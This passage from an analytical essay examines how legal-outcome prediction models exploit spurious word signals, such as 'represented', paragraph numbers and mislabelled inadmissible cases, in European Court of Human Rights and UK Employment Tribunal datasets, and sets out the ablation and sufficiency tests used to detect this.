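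The tree for another article may be a better candidate than the obvious one, Article 9, because nearly all Article 9 cases probably contain the word "religious". If 78 of the 81 did (an invented figure), a test for the word would set apart only three cases. It would divide the cases more evenly under an article where only some complaints concern religion, such as Article 14 on discrimination or Article 11 on freedom of assembly and association. Under Article 11, for instance, complaints by religious organisations might succeed more often than others because of the kinds of restriction that states had imposed on them. This is speculation that the published list cannot confirm or rule out.

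The absence of "religious" from the lists for tasks A and B is also hard to interpret, since the word seems likely to be a good sign of an Article 9 complaint. The researchers filtered out words that were too rare to be informative, and this may have removed "religious", because fewer than one case in a hundred involves Article 9. Or Ichim may have seen the word for those tasks and accepted it.

### Religion without Article 9, and Article 9 without religion

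The court's case law supports Ichim's second premise more strongly than her brief examples do. The guide lists the provisions most likely to overlap with Article 9, and only Article 8 is also among her examples. The others protect the rights to a fair trial, freedom of expression, freedom of assembly and association, property, and education in line with parents' convictions. When a complaint could fall under several articles, the court usually examines it under the one it considers most relevant.

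In *Pindo Mulla v. Spain* (2024), the court found a violation of Article 8, on private life, which it read in the light of Article 9. According to the court's legal summary, the applicant, a Jehovah's Witness, had registered an advance directive in 2017 refusing blood transfusions in all circumstances, even if her life was in danger. The following year, doctors gave her transfusions during emergency surgery.

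The patient refused a blood transfusion for religious reasons, but the violation lay in how the authorities decided to override her refusal. According to the court's notice, *Judgment concerning Spain* (2024), the decision to authorise the treatment was made without essential information about how she had recorded her wishes. Cranmer (2024), in *Jehovah's Witnesses, emergency surgery and blood products*, quotes the court's further finding that the later proceedings in Spain did not adequately address this omission or whether she had the capacity to decide for herself. A patient who had refused a transfusion for non-religious reasons could have made much the same complaint about the missing information.

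In *Pindo Mulla v. Spain*, the applicant complained under Articles 8 and 9, and the court treated the Article 9 complaint as part of the Article 8 one (Lesseliers, 2024). A dataset like LexGLUE would probably list both articles as allegedly violated but only Article 8 as violated. The word "religious" would then count slightly against a violation of Article 9, even though the applicant won and the court took her religious freedom into account.

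Article 9 cases can also have nothing to do with religion. In *G.K. and A.S. v. Switzerland* (July 2026), the court found that the Swiss authorities had violated freedom of thought and conscience in how they handled requests for a vegan diet from two applicants, one in pre-trial detention and the other in a psychiatric hospital. The applicants had received no reasoned response. The Commission had accepted veganism as a protected conviction in 1993, but according to Verfassungsblog's *Recognition Without a Meal* (2026), this was the first time the court itself had done so. A program that used "religious" to recognise Article 9 complaints could miss such a case.

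### Religion as a threshold and as a ground of discrimination

The objection to rejecting "detained" also applies to "religious", because the court uses the word in its own reasoning. Before finding a violation of Article 9, the court must establish that the applicant holds a protected belief and that the restricted act manifests it. In Eweida's case, it found that her behaviour was "a manifestation of her religious belief" and that Article 9 therefore protected it.

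This objection is correct on the literal wording of the test, but it matters little for prediction. The court usually declares a complaint inadmissible when the belief or act falls outside Article 9, as it did with Pastafarianism, and LexGLUE contains only admissible cases. Nearly all the cases in question have therefore passed the threshold already, so passing it cannot explain why half of them succeeded.

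The word "religious" is also a poor indicator of whether a complaint has passed the threshold. It would fit the complaint of the man with the leaflets, which did not pass, but not the vegans' complaint, which passed. A judge needs to know what the applicant believed, what the applicant did and how closely the two were connected.

The objection is stronger under Article 14, which prohibits discrimination in the enjoyment of Convention rights on grounds that include religion. As with nationality, the court has to discuss the ground to decide the complaint. In Ladele's case, the court compared her with a registrar who had no religious objection to same-sex unions, a comparison it could not have described without the word "religious" or an equivalent.

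The guide also describes cases in which national courts decided that children should live with one parent essentially because the other was a Jehovah's Witness. The applicants complained that the courts had relied on religion. Religion is much closer to being the reason for a violation in these cases than in Eweida's, where everyone accepted that her faith was genuine and the dispute was about a uniform.

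The court still has to decide whether the difference in treatment had an objective and reasonable justification. Ladele's employer wanted to provide its services without discriminating against same-sex couples. The court accepted that the policy had a particularly detrimental effect on her because of her religious beliefs, but ruled against her by five votes to two because the employer had stayed within its margin of appreciation.

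A bag of words also cannot show what role religion played in a decision. "The judge refused custody because of the mother's religious beliefs" and "the judge refused custody for reasons unrelated to the mother's religious beliefs" both contain "religious" once, but only the first describes possible discrimination. A lawyer could therefore reasonably accept that "religious" is relevant to an Article 14 complaint and still object to a program that predicted the outcome from it.

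### "Disability" under the UK Equality Act

The same problem arises in other areas of law. Under section 6 of the UK Equality Act 2010, a person has a disability if a physical or mental impairment has a substantial and long-term adverse effect on their ability to carry out normal day-to-day activities. The Act defines "substantial" as more than minor or trivial. An effect is long-term if it has lasted for at least 12 months, or is likely to last that long or for the rest of the person's life.

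Suppose two warehouse workers injure their backs, can no longer lift anything and lose their jobs. One recovers after four months, as the doctors had expected, and the other is still in pain after fourteen. Both bring claims for disability discrimination. The first worker's claim fails because the effect of the injury was not long-term, while the second worker probably meets the definition. Both decisions will use the word "disability" repeatedly. A tribunal that spends several pages explaining why a worker did not have a disability may use the word more often than one that accepts in a sentence that a worker did.

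The words of the definition would not help much either, for the same reason that the quotations from Article 8 did not help much in the 2016 study. The decisive difference between the two workers is the length of time, which a word-level predictor receives as the separate words "four" and "fourteen". Either word could also refer to years of service or the number of boxes on a pallet.

British Airways did not dispute that Eweida was a Christian, but employers often dispute that a worker has a disability, and the tribunal then has to decide. So "disability", unlike "religious", names a legal conclusion as well as a subject. For a few conditions, a single word nearly settles that conclusion, because the Act automatically treats cancer, HIV infection and multiple sclerosis as disabilities. If the facts state that the claimant has cancer, the tribunal does not need to ask how long the effects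 will last. But a program that only counts words cannot tell whether the person with cancer is the claimant or a relative the claimant was caring for.

A worker who meets the definition can still lose the case. A worker dismissed because of long absences caused by a disability may have a claim, but the employer can defend the dismissal as a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. The tribunal then weighs the employer's reasons against the effect on the worker, much as the European Court did for Eweida and Chaplin.

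## How words come to predict outcomes without being reasons

A word can predict how the court ruled because of where the clerks put a sentence, which cases the database contains, or how a researcher recorded the outcomes. These causes can affect a program's weights even if nobody knows about them. Researchers usually measure which words go with which outcome first, and then look at the documents to find out why.

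### Measuring the association

Scoring words by the share of their cases that had a given outcome favours rare words, because a word that occurs in a single case always scores 100% for one outcome. *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models* (2019), a study of programs that check claims against evidence, therefore used local mutual information (LMI), and Santosh and colleagues applied the same measure to legal cases.

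LMI builds on pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how common a word t is among texts with the outcome y with how common it is overall:

PMI(t, y) = log [p(t | y) / p(t)]

PMI is zero if the word is equally common whatever the outcome, and positive if it is more common with y. It still favours rare words, so LMI multiplies it by the probability of finding the word and the outcome together:

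LMI(t, y) = p(t, y) × PMI(t, y)

The ratio inside the logarithm also equals p(y | t) / p(y), which is easier to calculate by hand. *AmbiFC* (2021), another fact-checking study, uses this form. In the 2019 dataset, half of the 7,100 training cases are labelled "no violation". The word "represented" occurs in about 3,017 cases, and about 2,413 of those (80%) have that label. If we count cases rather than individual occurrences, the word's PMI with "no violation" is log(0.80/0.50), or 0.47, and its LMI is 2,413/7,100 × 0.47, or 0.16. A hypothetical word that occurs in only five cases, all labelled "no violation", would have a higher PMI of 0.69 but a much lower LMI of 0.0005.

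Santosh and colleagues kept the words whose LMI scores for the two outcomes differed by an unusually large amount. These words were both common and linked to the outcome.

### Removing words and retraining

LMI treats each word separately, so it can't show which words a program would use when the others are also available. To find out, Santosh and colleagues trained a decision tree of depth three on the remaining words. They noted the words it used, removed them from the vocabulary and trained a new tree, repeating this several times. Ichim then sorted the combined list of words.

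The repetition matters because words from the same stock sentence carry almost the same information. Once a tree has tested for "represented", a test for "practising" separates few additional cases, so the algorithm does not select it. When "represented" is removed, "practising" may become the best test available. A single larger tree would also use more words, but its lower tests apply only to small groups of cases, so it could miss words that predict well across the whole collection.

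For task J, predicting whether the court found any violation, the trees' score fell steeply after the fifth round of removing words, because a fairly small set of words had supplied most of the useful information. For task B, predicting which articles the applicant alleged were violated, the score barely fell, because the facts contain so many words about police misconduct or court proceedings that others could replace the ones removed. The method is therefore better at finding a few strong signals than a weak signal spread over hundreds of words.

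### "Represented"

"Represented" occurs in 17% of the 3,551 training cases with a violation and in 68% of the 3,549 labelled "no violation". Converted into approximate numbers of cases, the percentages give this table:

| | Violation | No violation |
|---|---|---|
| Facts contain "represented" | 604 | 2,413 |
| Facts do not contain it | 2,947 | 1,136 |

Consider a rule that predicts no violation if the facts contain "represented", and a violation otherwise. It is right in 2,413 + 2,947 = 5,360 of the 7,100 cases, or 75.5%, where guessing would be right in half. Its macro-F1 is also about 75, which is at least in the same range as the 71.8 scored by the linear SVM of Chalkidis and colleagues. The two scores do not show which is better, because the SVM had the harder task of predicting later cases that it had not been trained on.

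These numbers result from the layout of the documents and don't show that hiring a lawyer hurts an applicant's chances. In a judgment on an admissible case, the applicant's name, nationality and lawyer appear in a "Procedure" section before the facts. The dataset contains only the facts, so it leaves that section out. A decision that rejects a case as inadmissible usually has this information at the start of the facts instead. Santosh and colleagues found that almost all inadmissible cases in the dataset open with the same formula.

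Of the 3,549 cases labelled "no violation", 2,608 were inadmissible. If "represented" were as common in the other 941 as in the violation cases, it would appear in about 160 of them. The remaining 2,250 or so "no violation" cases containing the word would then be inadmissible ones, or 86% of all the inadmissible cases. The word therefore mainly indicates the type of document. Adding it to the facts of a violation case could also reverse neural models' predictions.

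### Non-violations that were not non-violations

The layout mattered more because the dataset did not separate inadmissible cases from the rest. Chalkidis and colleagues labelled a case positive if the court had found a violation of any article, and negative otherwise. A complaint filed too late therefore received the same negative label as one the court had examined in full and rejected.

*Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* includes a recount of the cases labelled as non-violations:

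| | Training | Development | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled "no violation" | 3,549 | 690 | 1,024 |
| Wholly inadmissible | 2,612 | 527 | 631 |
| Partly inadmissible | 24 | 3 | 5 |
| Actual non-violations | 652 | 109 | 382 |

Only 18% of the training cases with this label, and 37% of the test cases, were actual non-violations. Excluding the actual non-violations and the inadmissible cases leaves 261 training cases with some other fault. These include what the paper calls implicit violations, where the outcome summary lacks the expected keywords. For example, a summary might mention only an award of compensation, which implies that the court found a violation.

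The figure of 652 depends on excluding every inadmissible case, and researchers disagree about whether to do that. In *Automatic Judgement Forecasting for Pending Applications* (2021), Medvedeva, Üstun and colleagues counted as non-violations the complaints that the court had rejected as inadmissible on their merits, arguing that these are the clearer cases. That is reasonable for a complaint that the court found manifestly ill-founded, but not for one that missed the deadline. The recount does not separate the two, so some of the 2,612 labels may be defensible. Whether or not the labels are correct, they still attach "no violation" to documents with a different layout.

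Alongside the recount, the researchers built a new dataset from the court's database, with 1,573 non-violation cases and no inadmissible ones. A hierarchical version of LEGAL-BERT reached an F1 score of 0.77 on a balanced selection from it. Mislabelled cases therefore cannot fully explain successful prediction, although the new dataset still uses texts that the court finished writing after deciding the cases.

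### Paragraph numbers and length

The court numbers the paragraphs of a judgment from the beginning, and the "Procedure" section takes up the first few numbers, so the facts of an admissible case start partway through the sequence. In the training data for task J, the first paragraph number in the text averaged 6.1 for violations and 1.8 for non-violations, counting texts without numbers as zero. A word-level predictor treats numbers as words and can use a low one as a sign that a case is inadmissible. Santosh and colleagues deleted the numbers before training their adjusted models, and a model trained with the numbers did very badly when tested without them.

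The facts were also longer in violation cases, averaging 55 sentences against 35. The court tends to need fewer facts to reject an inadmissible complaint than to decide an admissible one. A program can pick up this difference even if nobody gives it the length, because a longer text is more likely to contain any given word. Suppose a word has a 2% chance of appearing in each sentence, whatever the case is about. The chance that it appears at least once in a text of n sentences is

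1 − 0.98ⁿ

which is 67% for 55 sentences and 51% for 35. The word would seem to predict violations although it had nothing to do with them. This may be how words like "could", "also" and "one" got into some of the trees. Dividing word counts by the length of the text reduces the problem for a linear classifier, but not for a tree that tests only whether a word is present.

### The respondent state

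The mix of states that applicants complained about also differed between the two labels. Santosh and colleagues give prison overcrowding and procedural issues in child abduction cases as examples of problems particular to certain states. If a state's prisons are overcrowded, many prisoners there will complain under Article 3 and many will win. The names of its cities, currency and courts will then appear more often in cases with a violation, and a predictor can use any of them in place of the state's name.

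Santosh and colleagues did not want their models to rely on the state's identity, since a judge should not find a violation just because of which government is involved. Medvedeva and colleagues kept place names in their texts, noting that some countries are notorious for violating particular rights and that the judges know this too. A state's record can improve a forecast, but the court has to decide what happened to the individual applicant, and small cells elsewhere in a country are not a reason to rule for a prisoner whose own cell was large.

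### Facts finished after the decision

Even when the labels are correct and all the judgments share a layout, the wording of the facts may depend on the outcome. Medvedeva and McBride (2023), in *Legal Judgment Prediction*, explain that the facts in a judgment emerge during the proceedings. The parties revise their accounts in response to each other, witnesses change their statements, and courts, especially lower ones, settle disputed points. Judges also leave out facts that are irrelevant to the rules they apply. Medvedeva and McBride found that only 12 of 171 papers (7%) on predicting court decisions clearly used information available before the decision.

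Medvedeva and colleagues measured the difference for the European Court of Human Rights. Before examining the merits of some complaints, the court sends the government a summary of the applicant's account with a list of questions. It publishes this document, often years before the judgment. The researchers trained the same kinds of model on these early documents and, separately, on the facts from the final texts of the same cases. The table gives macro-F1 by the year of the test cases.

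| Test year | SVM, early summary | SVM, final facts | Hierarchical BERT, early summary | Hierarchical BERT, final facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 64 | 75 | 66 | 82 |
| 2017 | 65 | 78 | 66 | 84 |
| 2018 | 66 | 78 | 67 | 83 |
| 2019 | 65 | 79 | 64 | 92 |
| 2020 | 61 | 62 | 60 | 56 |

For the first four years, models did much better with the final facts than with the summaries. In 2019, the difference was 28 points for the BERT model. The final texts were slightly longer, but shortening them to match the summaries made little difference to the SVM's results. Medvedeva and colleagues concluded that the ruling affects how the court formulates the facts.

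Hindsight is probably part of the explanation, but the experiment can't show how much. The final facts also contain better information, because they include the government's side, while the early summaries give only the applicant's. The sample also includes inadmissible cases, labelled "no violation". If the final texts of those cases opened with the usual formula, the word "represented" would have helped prediction here too. The early summaries presumably all followed one format, so they would not have provided that clue.

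In the 2020 results with the final facts, the models recognised more than 90% of the non-violations in most runs but only 38 to 46% of the violations. Medvedeva and colleagues looked for a cause in the length, vocabulary and format of the cases and in the states involved, but found none. One possible cause is that judgments in admissible cases had begun to name the applicant's lawyer in the facts, which a model trained on older cases would take as a sign of no violation. This is only a guess, because Medvedeva and colleagues report that the format stayed the same.

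Researchers call it leakage when wording written after a decision gives away the outcome. Single words seem less prone to it than phrases. In Watson and colleagues' study of UK employment cases, legal annotators marked the claims whose descriptions contained clues to the result, about a quarter of the test set. Most of the trained models did better on the marked claims than on the rest, but the one that used only single words did not. The phrase "claimant failed to" suggests a loss, but its words reveal little separately. Medvedeva and colleagues' models fit this pattern. The hundred sequences with the largest weights averaged about 2.5 words in the SVM trained on final facts and 1.4 in the one trained on early summaries.

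*Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) reports that some of its fact descriptions contain the answer, because they mention the number of the article that the program is supposed to identify. The researchers replaced every number in the texts, including dates and sums of money, with a fixed character, because references to articles take too many forms to be removed reliably.

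### Base rates

Complaints about different subjects succeed at different rates, so a word that identifies the subject also helps predict the result. Santosh and colleagues calculated these rates for the 9,000 training cases in LexGLUE, all of which were admissible.

| Article | Subject | Cases alleging a violation | Violation found when alleged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Life | 6.9% | 79% |
| 3 | Torture and ill-treatment | 19.3% | 75% |
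| 5 | Liberty and security | 18.0% | 81% |
| 6 | Fair trial | 60.4% | 85% |
| 8 | Private and family life | 11.7% | 65% |
| 9 | Thought, conscience and religion | 0.9% | 49% |
| 10 | Expression | 4.9% | 63% |
| 11 | Assembly and association | 1.8% | 67% |
| 14 | Discrimination | 4.9% | 31% |
| 1 of Protocol 1 | Property | 17.3% | 87% |

In these cases, 85.49% of complaints under Article 6 succeeded, so a program that recognised complaints about unfair trials and always predicted success would be right that often. Across all ten articles, a program that predicted a violation for every allegation except those under Articles 9 and 14 would be correct for about 80% of the allegations, without any information about what the state had done.

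High base rates also hide poor performance on complaints that fail. *On the Role of Negative Precedent in Legal Outcome Prediction* (2022) describes a leading model that scored an F1 of about 75 on positive outcomes but about 10 on negative ones, worse than random guessing.

Unlike the paragraph numbers, these rates are real features of the court's work, but they hold only for admissible cases. The court rejects most applications as inadmissible, so someone deciding whether to complain about an unfair trial should not expect an 85% chance of winning.

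### Confounding, reverse causation and wrong labels

Confounding occurs when some third factor influences both the text and the outcome. In reverse causation, the outcome influences the text. A labelling error is different from both, because the dataset records an outcome that the court never reached. Santosh and colleagues call their method "deconfounding" but say that they use the term loosely, to cover reverse causation and other misleading correlations as well. A stricter classification looks like this:

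| Signal | Why it goes with the outcome | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| "Represented" and low paragraph numbers | Rejecting a case as inadmissible leads to a different document layout | Reverse causation, combined with a labelling error |
| Short facts | A simple defect, such as a missed deadline, leads both to rejection and to a short account | Confounding, combined with a labelling error |
| Names of states and places | Conditions in a state affect both who complains and who wins | Confounding |
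| Selective or revealing wording | The court finishes the facts after deciding | Reverse causation |
| Words for the subject | The type of complaint affects both the vocabulary and the chance of success | Confounding |

Some of these classifications are debatable. Santosh and colleagues treat the layout as a confounder for simplicity, but acknowledge that this is reverse causation if the layout depends on the outcome. They call the respondent state a spurious correlation rather than a confounder, because certain violations are claimed more often against a few governments. "Spurious correlation" would be the better description if the state's identity only reflected which cases reached the database.

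Each problem needs a different remedy. Removing the inadmissible cases corrects most of the wrong labels and removes the signal from the layout, but the court still finishes writing the remaining texts after its decision. Using documents written before the decision prevents the outcome from influencing the text, but it doesn't remove the subject or the state, which an applicant's first letter would already mention.

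### Judges' breakfasts and shirt buttons

Pasquale and Cashwell raised a more basic doubt about the 2016 study, which had predicted outcomes with 79% accuracy, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They imagined researchers who recorded everything about the judges' lives, including the calories in their breakfasts and the size of their shirt buttons. They argued that with enough measurements, some irrelevant combination could predict outcomes about as well. They suspected that drawing enough combinations from a bag of words would also produce meaningless relationships.

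A program can look accurate by relying on words that match outcomes by chance, especially when researchers test it on the cases used to train it. The 2016 study had 2,000 word sequences as inputs and no more than 254 cases for any article. With more inputs than cases, a linear classifier can usually fit even randomly assigned labels, whether or not the inputs have anything to do with the cases.

But Aletras and colleagues measured accuracy on cases that they had left out of training. A chance pattern in one set of cases has no tendency to recur in another, so a classifier trained on buttons should be right about half the time on new cases. With 584 test cases, the standard deviation of such a result is

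√(0.5 × 0.5 / 584) ≈ 0.021

or about two percentage points. An accuracy of 79% is some fourteen standard deviations above 50%. The calculation is approximate, because the ten rounds of training used overlapping cases, and the researchers also compared several kinds of input before reporting the best. Neither is likely to explain a gap of 29 points. Trying a huge number of measurements on the same test cases and keeping the winner would defeat the safeguard, but the study did nothing on that scale.

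A small change makes Pasquale and Cashwell's example more troubling. Suppose the court's canteen serves porridge on Thursdays, the same day the judges reject inadmissible cases. Porridge would then predict "no violation" in the training cases and in every new case from that court for as long as the timetable lasted. A held-out test would correctly confirm the pattern but would not reveal that it came from the timetable.

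The link between "represented" and the outcome is an artefact, a regularity that comes from how people wrote, selected or labelled the texts and that appears in both the training and test cases. As *Swiss-Judgment-Prediction* (2021) points out, Aletras and colleagues divided their cases at random instead of by date, so both sets came from the same years. Chalkidis and colleagues were stricter and tested only on cases later than those used for training. This protects against patterns that fade over time, but the court's layout lasted and the same labelling rule applied to both periods. Inadmissible cases make up 62% of the supposed non-violations in the test set, so a program still scored better by recognising them.

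Pasquale and Cashwell separately object that the 2016 study "predicted" decisions from texts released at the same time as the decisions. According to Medvedeva and colleagues, the input texts even included arguments of the court that referred to the outcome. Testing on cases left out of training does not resolve this objection either if the texts of those cases contain the same clues.

A program can benefit from such clues without any training. In *Multi-Legal-Bench*, Ovcharov (2026) tested a simple search on tasks built from the records of national courts. The search looked for the names of the possible answers near the start of each document. It classified Dutch documents by type with 96% accuracy, compared with 50% for always giving the most common answer. Every Lithuanian document came with a header from the court's website that stated the type of case. The search identified the type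 of court correctly in 75% of these documents with the header and 49% without it. On the only task that involved predicting outcomes, which used French decisions with the ruling removed, the search was 32% accurate, the same as always giving the most common answer.

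## Testing whether a model relies on a word

A word can predict outcomes in a set of cases even if a model trained on those cases does not use it. Researchers have to run an experiment to find out whether and how the model uses the word. Different experiments answer three different questions.

| Question | Experiment | Sign that the answer is yes |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency: can the suspect words predict outcomes on their own? | Train a new model on those words alone | It scores well above guessing |
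| Reliance: does the trained model use them? | Add, remove or replace the words in the test cases, without retraining | The model's output changes |
| Dispensability: can a model do without them? | Remove the words and train a new model | It scores about as well as before |

Researchers call the removal of inputs "ablation", whether they remove them before training or at test time. The timing matters because a model can learn to use other signals in place of the missing words only if the words are removed before training.

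The rule that predicted "no violation" whenever the facts contained "represented" was a sufficiency test. It was right in 75.5% of cases, but this does not show whether a neural model trained on the same cases uses the word.

### Inserting "represented" and deleting paragraph numbers

Santosh and colleagues tested whether their trained neural models relied on the word "represented" by inserting it into the facts of a case in which the court had found a violation. The models changed their prediction to "no violation". Nothing else in the text had changed, so the word must have caused the switch. They do not report how many cases they tried or how often the prediction changed, so the test shows that the models could rely on the word, but not how many predictions depended on it.

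They also deleted the paragraph numbers, which tend to be lower in inadmissible cases. When they tested the baseline model for task J on texts without these numbers, its macro-F1 fell from 81.23 to 51.16. Tossing a coin for each case in this test set would give about 49.

Deleting the numbers from every test case made the texts unlike most of those the model had trained on, because almost all the training texts had numbers, apart from some very short inadmissible cases. Some of the errors may have come from that unfamiliarity, so the result does not mean that the numbers had supplied nearly all of the model's useful information.

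Santosh and colleagues then trained the same kind of model on texts without numbers. It scored 82.67, slightly higher than the original model, even though the original had relied heavily on the numbers. The new model may still have relied on signals with no legal content, because the texts still contained "represented" and the other words of the opening formula, and inadmissible cases were still shorter.

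In another experiment, Santosh and colleagues left Ichim's rejected words in the texts but trained the model to rely on them less. They attached a second classifier that used the model's internal representation of a case to predict which of the rejected words the text contained. They then trained the model to predict outcomes while making this second classifier fail. With this extra training, macro-F1 fell from 82.67 to 82.00 on task J and rose from 67.32 to 69.49 on task A|B. The models could apparently replace whatever the rejected words had contributed, although this training does not guarantee that a model has stopped using a word completely.

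### The Employment Tribunal experiments

Watson and colleagues answered all three questions with one dataset. They collected 33,158 claims from 13,253 decisions of the UK Employment Tribunal. A decision often settles several claims, such as one for unfair dismissal and another for unpaid wages, and the dataset lists each claim's outcome separately. This avoids the problem with *Eweida and Others*, where one label covered four applicants.

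Claimants won 39.5% of the claims and lost 48.8%. The remaining 11.7% had some other result, such as an order to provide more evidence. The "loss" category also includes claims that the claimant withdrew or settled, so a worker who accepted a payment from the employer could count as having lost even though the tribunal did not reject the claim.

The models received summaries of the facts rather than the full decisions. The summaries averaged about 81 words and punctuation marks, and each came with a short description of the claim, such as "discrimination due to age". Language models wrote both the summaries and the descriptions, and the instructions for the summaries were designed to keep outcomes out. A language model also labelled the outcomes of the 32,030 training claims, while a human expert labelled those of the 1,128 test claims.

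The best model, a linear classifier that used the 5,000 most common three-word phrases, had a macro-F1 of 62.27. Watson and colleagues prompted DeepSeek, a large language model, to predict the outcomes directly, and it scored 47 without examples and 54 with five.

The researchers had DeepSeek sort all 5,000 phrases to find those that might reveal outcomes. It selected 200 (4%), including "claimant failed to" and "sought to amend". The researchers then ran three experiments with these phrases.

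| Model | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Trained and tested with all 5,000 phrases | 62.27 |
| Trained on the 200 selected phrases alone | 56.07 |
| Trained on all 5,000, tested with the 200 masked | 60.85 |
| Retrained without the 200 | 61.62 |

The 200 phrases alone were enough to achieve most of the full model's performance. Predicting a loss every time would score about 22 if the test claims had the same mix of outcomes as the whole dataset. On that assumption, the 200 phrases achieved about 34 of the 40 points that the full model gained over this baseline.

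The evidence for reliance is weaker. Masking the phrases at test time lowered performance by 1.42 points, and retraining recovered about half of that. If these were differences in accuracy, one point would be only about 11 of the 1,128 test claims. The selected phrases were also more likely than the others to have very large weights, which is some further evidence of reliance.

The number of the 200 phrases that reveal an outcome is also uncertain. The two lawyers who checked a sample of 30 agreed with each other on 73% of them. The doctoral candidate agreed with DeepSeek on 67% and the professor on 53%. DeepSeek had classified 20 of the 30 as revealing, so a person who called every phrase revealing would also have agreed with it on 67%.

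One of the selected phrases, "unauthorised deduction from", had a large weight towards a win. It is part of the usual name for a claim about unpaid wages, so it may predict a win because such claims often succeed. If so, it indicates what the case is about, like "detained", rather than leaking the outcome.

### Human experts and the single-word model

Two doctoral students specialising in employment law predicted the same test claims from the same summaries and descriptions. They scored about 51, lower than the model given only the 200 phrases.

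Watson and colleagues warn against taking this as evidence of superior legal reasoning. The classifiers had trained on thousands of claims with known outcomes, so they could learn how often each type of claim succeeds. The students had only their own knowledge and a short summary, without the documents a lawyer would ask for when advising a real client. Their instructions suggested spending an average of a minute and a half on each claim.

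The clues that annotators had found in some claims did not help the single-word model. On a scale from 0 to 1, it scored 0.01 lower on those claims than on the others.

This comparison doesn't show that the single-word model avoided irrelevant words. The annotators looked for language that would reveal the outcome to a human reader, and nobody would mark "represented" or "november" for that reason. The comparison also uses two different groups of claims, rather than the same claims with and without the clues. If the claims with clues were harder to predict for other reasons, that could hide a benefit from the clues.

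### How words can be sufficient but dispensable

Because different words often carry the same information, 200 phrases alone could achieve most of a model's score, yet removing them barely lowers it.

Suppose that "represented", "practising" and "lawyer" appear together in every "no violation" case and never appear in any other case. If x₁, x₂ and x₃ are 1 when the corresponding word is present and 0 when it is absent, a linear SVM would spread the weight equally across the three words:

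score = −1 + ⅔x₁ + ⅔x₂ + ⅔x₃

Here, a positive score means "no violation". The score is 1 when all three words are present and −1 when none are. Deleting "represented" from a case that contains all three lowers the score to ⅓, so the prediction stays the same. Deleting two of the words lowers it to −⅓ and reverses the prediction. Yet any one of the words would be enough on its own to train a perfect classifier.

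A researcher who deleted only "represented" and checked only the predicted outcome might conclude that the model did not use the word. The drop in the score from 1 to ⅓ shows that the model did use it. It is therefore better to record the score as well as the prediction, and to remove related words together as well as one at a time.

The tribunal phrases overlap in a similar way. The model scores 56.07 with only the 200 selected phrases, 61.62 with only the other 4,800, and 62.27 with all 5,000. The selected phrases therefore add only 0.65 points to the score from the other 4,800. How much they contribute depends on which other phrases the model has.

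Watson and colleagues conclude from the retrained model's score that models can extract "genuine legal signals" once the shortcuts are gone. The experiment supports only the weaker conclusion that some useful signals remain. These could include legally relevant facts, but also the type of claim or revealing phrases that DeepSeek missed.

### Why the two courts gave different results

Deleting paragraph numbers cost the Strasbourg model 30 points, while masking 200 phrases cost the tribunal model less than two. Several differences between the studies could explain this:

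- **How common the signal was.** Numbers ran through nearly every Strasbourg text. A tribunal summary of about 81 words has room for only a few of the 200 phrases, and many summaries probably contained none.
- **What the models received.** The Strasbourg model used the court's own text, including traces of its layout. In the tribunal study, a language model had rewritten the facts, which removed the original layout and probably many of the clues.
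- **The type of model.** Masking a phrase in a linear classifier removes that phrase's contribution and leaves the others alone. In a neural model, deleting a number can also change how the model represents the words around it.
- **The labels.** Most of the Strasbourg cases labelled "no violation" were inadmissible, so any feature that identified those documents was very useful. The tribunal data had no comparable split.

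The studies do not show which of these differences mattered most. Both models performed worse when the researchers removed the suspect material at test time, and retraining recovered at least part of the lost performance in both studies.

### Five percent of the words

A test of LEGAL-BERT on Strasbourg cases seems to show that it depends on very few words. Chen, Zhang and colleagues, in *Rethinking the Development of Large Language Models from the Causal Perspective*, masked the words of each case one at a time and measured how much the model's score for the correct answer fell:

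F(dᵢ) = o(D) − o(D′)

o(D) is the score for the correct answer given the full text D, and D′ is the same text with the word dᵢ masked. The researchers ranked the words by the difference between the two scores and kept the top 5%, or about 125 words in a 2,500-word description. Predictions based on those words alone retained 92.13% of LEGAL-BERT's original performance. Many of the highest-ranked items were punctuation marks or function words such as "the" and "of".

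This is a sufficiency test, but Chen and colleagues used the correct answer to choose the words, so the selection contained information about the outcome. If a case had evidence pointing both ways, the method would favour words that pushed the model towards the right answer and drop those that pushed it away. Nobody could choose words this way for an undecided case, so the figure probably overstates how well 5% of the words can predict outcomes.

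Common function words such as "the" occur many times in every case, so they could appear often among the selected words even if each occurrence had little effect.

The same researchers tested reliance by masking a single word in each text. On task A, this changed 0.4% of LEGAL-BERT's predictions and 18.1% of the predictions made by Longformer, a model designed for long texts. Two models trained on the same cases can therefore differ greatly in how much a single word affects their predictions.

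Individual examples can make such changes seem more common than they are. *Knowledge is Power* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the work, describes a case in which LEGAL-BERT predicted only a violation of Article 3. When one occurrence of "the" was removed, it also predicted a violation of Article 5. Such changes were rare for this model.

Removing a paragraph number also left 99.8% of LEGAL-BERT's predictions on task A unchanged. Santosh and colleagues observed a collapse instead, but they deleted all the numbers at once and used the 2019 dataset. Task A uses LexGLUE, which has no inadmissible cases, so a model can't use low paragraph numbers to identify them.

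### Tests with known rules

With real cases, nobody has a complete list of the rules and facts that produced each outcome. Bench-Capon (1993), in *Neural Networks and Open Texture*, avoided this problem by inventing a welfare benefit and generating the cases by computer. The benefit helped pensioners pay for visits to a spouse in hospital, and it had six conditions:

1. The claimant had reached pension age, which was 60 for women and 65 for men.
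2. The claimant had paid contributions in four of the last five relevant years.
3. The claimant was the patient's spouse.
4. The claimant was not absent from the UK.
5. The claimant's capital did not exceed a fixed limit.
6. The hospital was within a certain distance if the patient was staying there, or beyond that distance if the patient was an out-patient.

Each case had 12 relevant facts and 52 irrelevant ones, all given as numbers. Bench-Capon trained three small neural networks on 2,400 cases, half of which met all the conditions. The networks were right on 98.75% to 99.25% of new cases.

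Bench-Capon then tested the age condition using cases that met the other five conditions and varied only in the claimant's age and sex. Two of the networks treated people of almost any age as old enough. The third applied an age limit that was far too low. All three networks ignored the distance condition.

They could still score about 99% because most of the unsuccessful claims failed more than one condition. Bench-Capon had designed 200 claims to fail each condition, and each of these had roughly an even chance of failing any other condition too. A network that applied only k of the six conditions would wrongly accept about this many of the 1,200 unsuccessful claims:

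(1200 − 200k) / 2ᵏ

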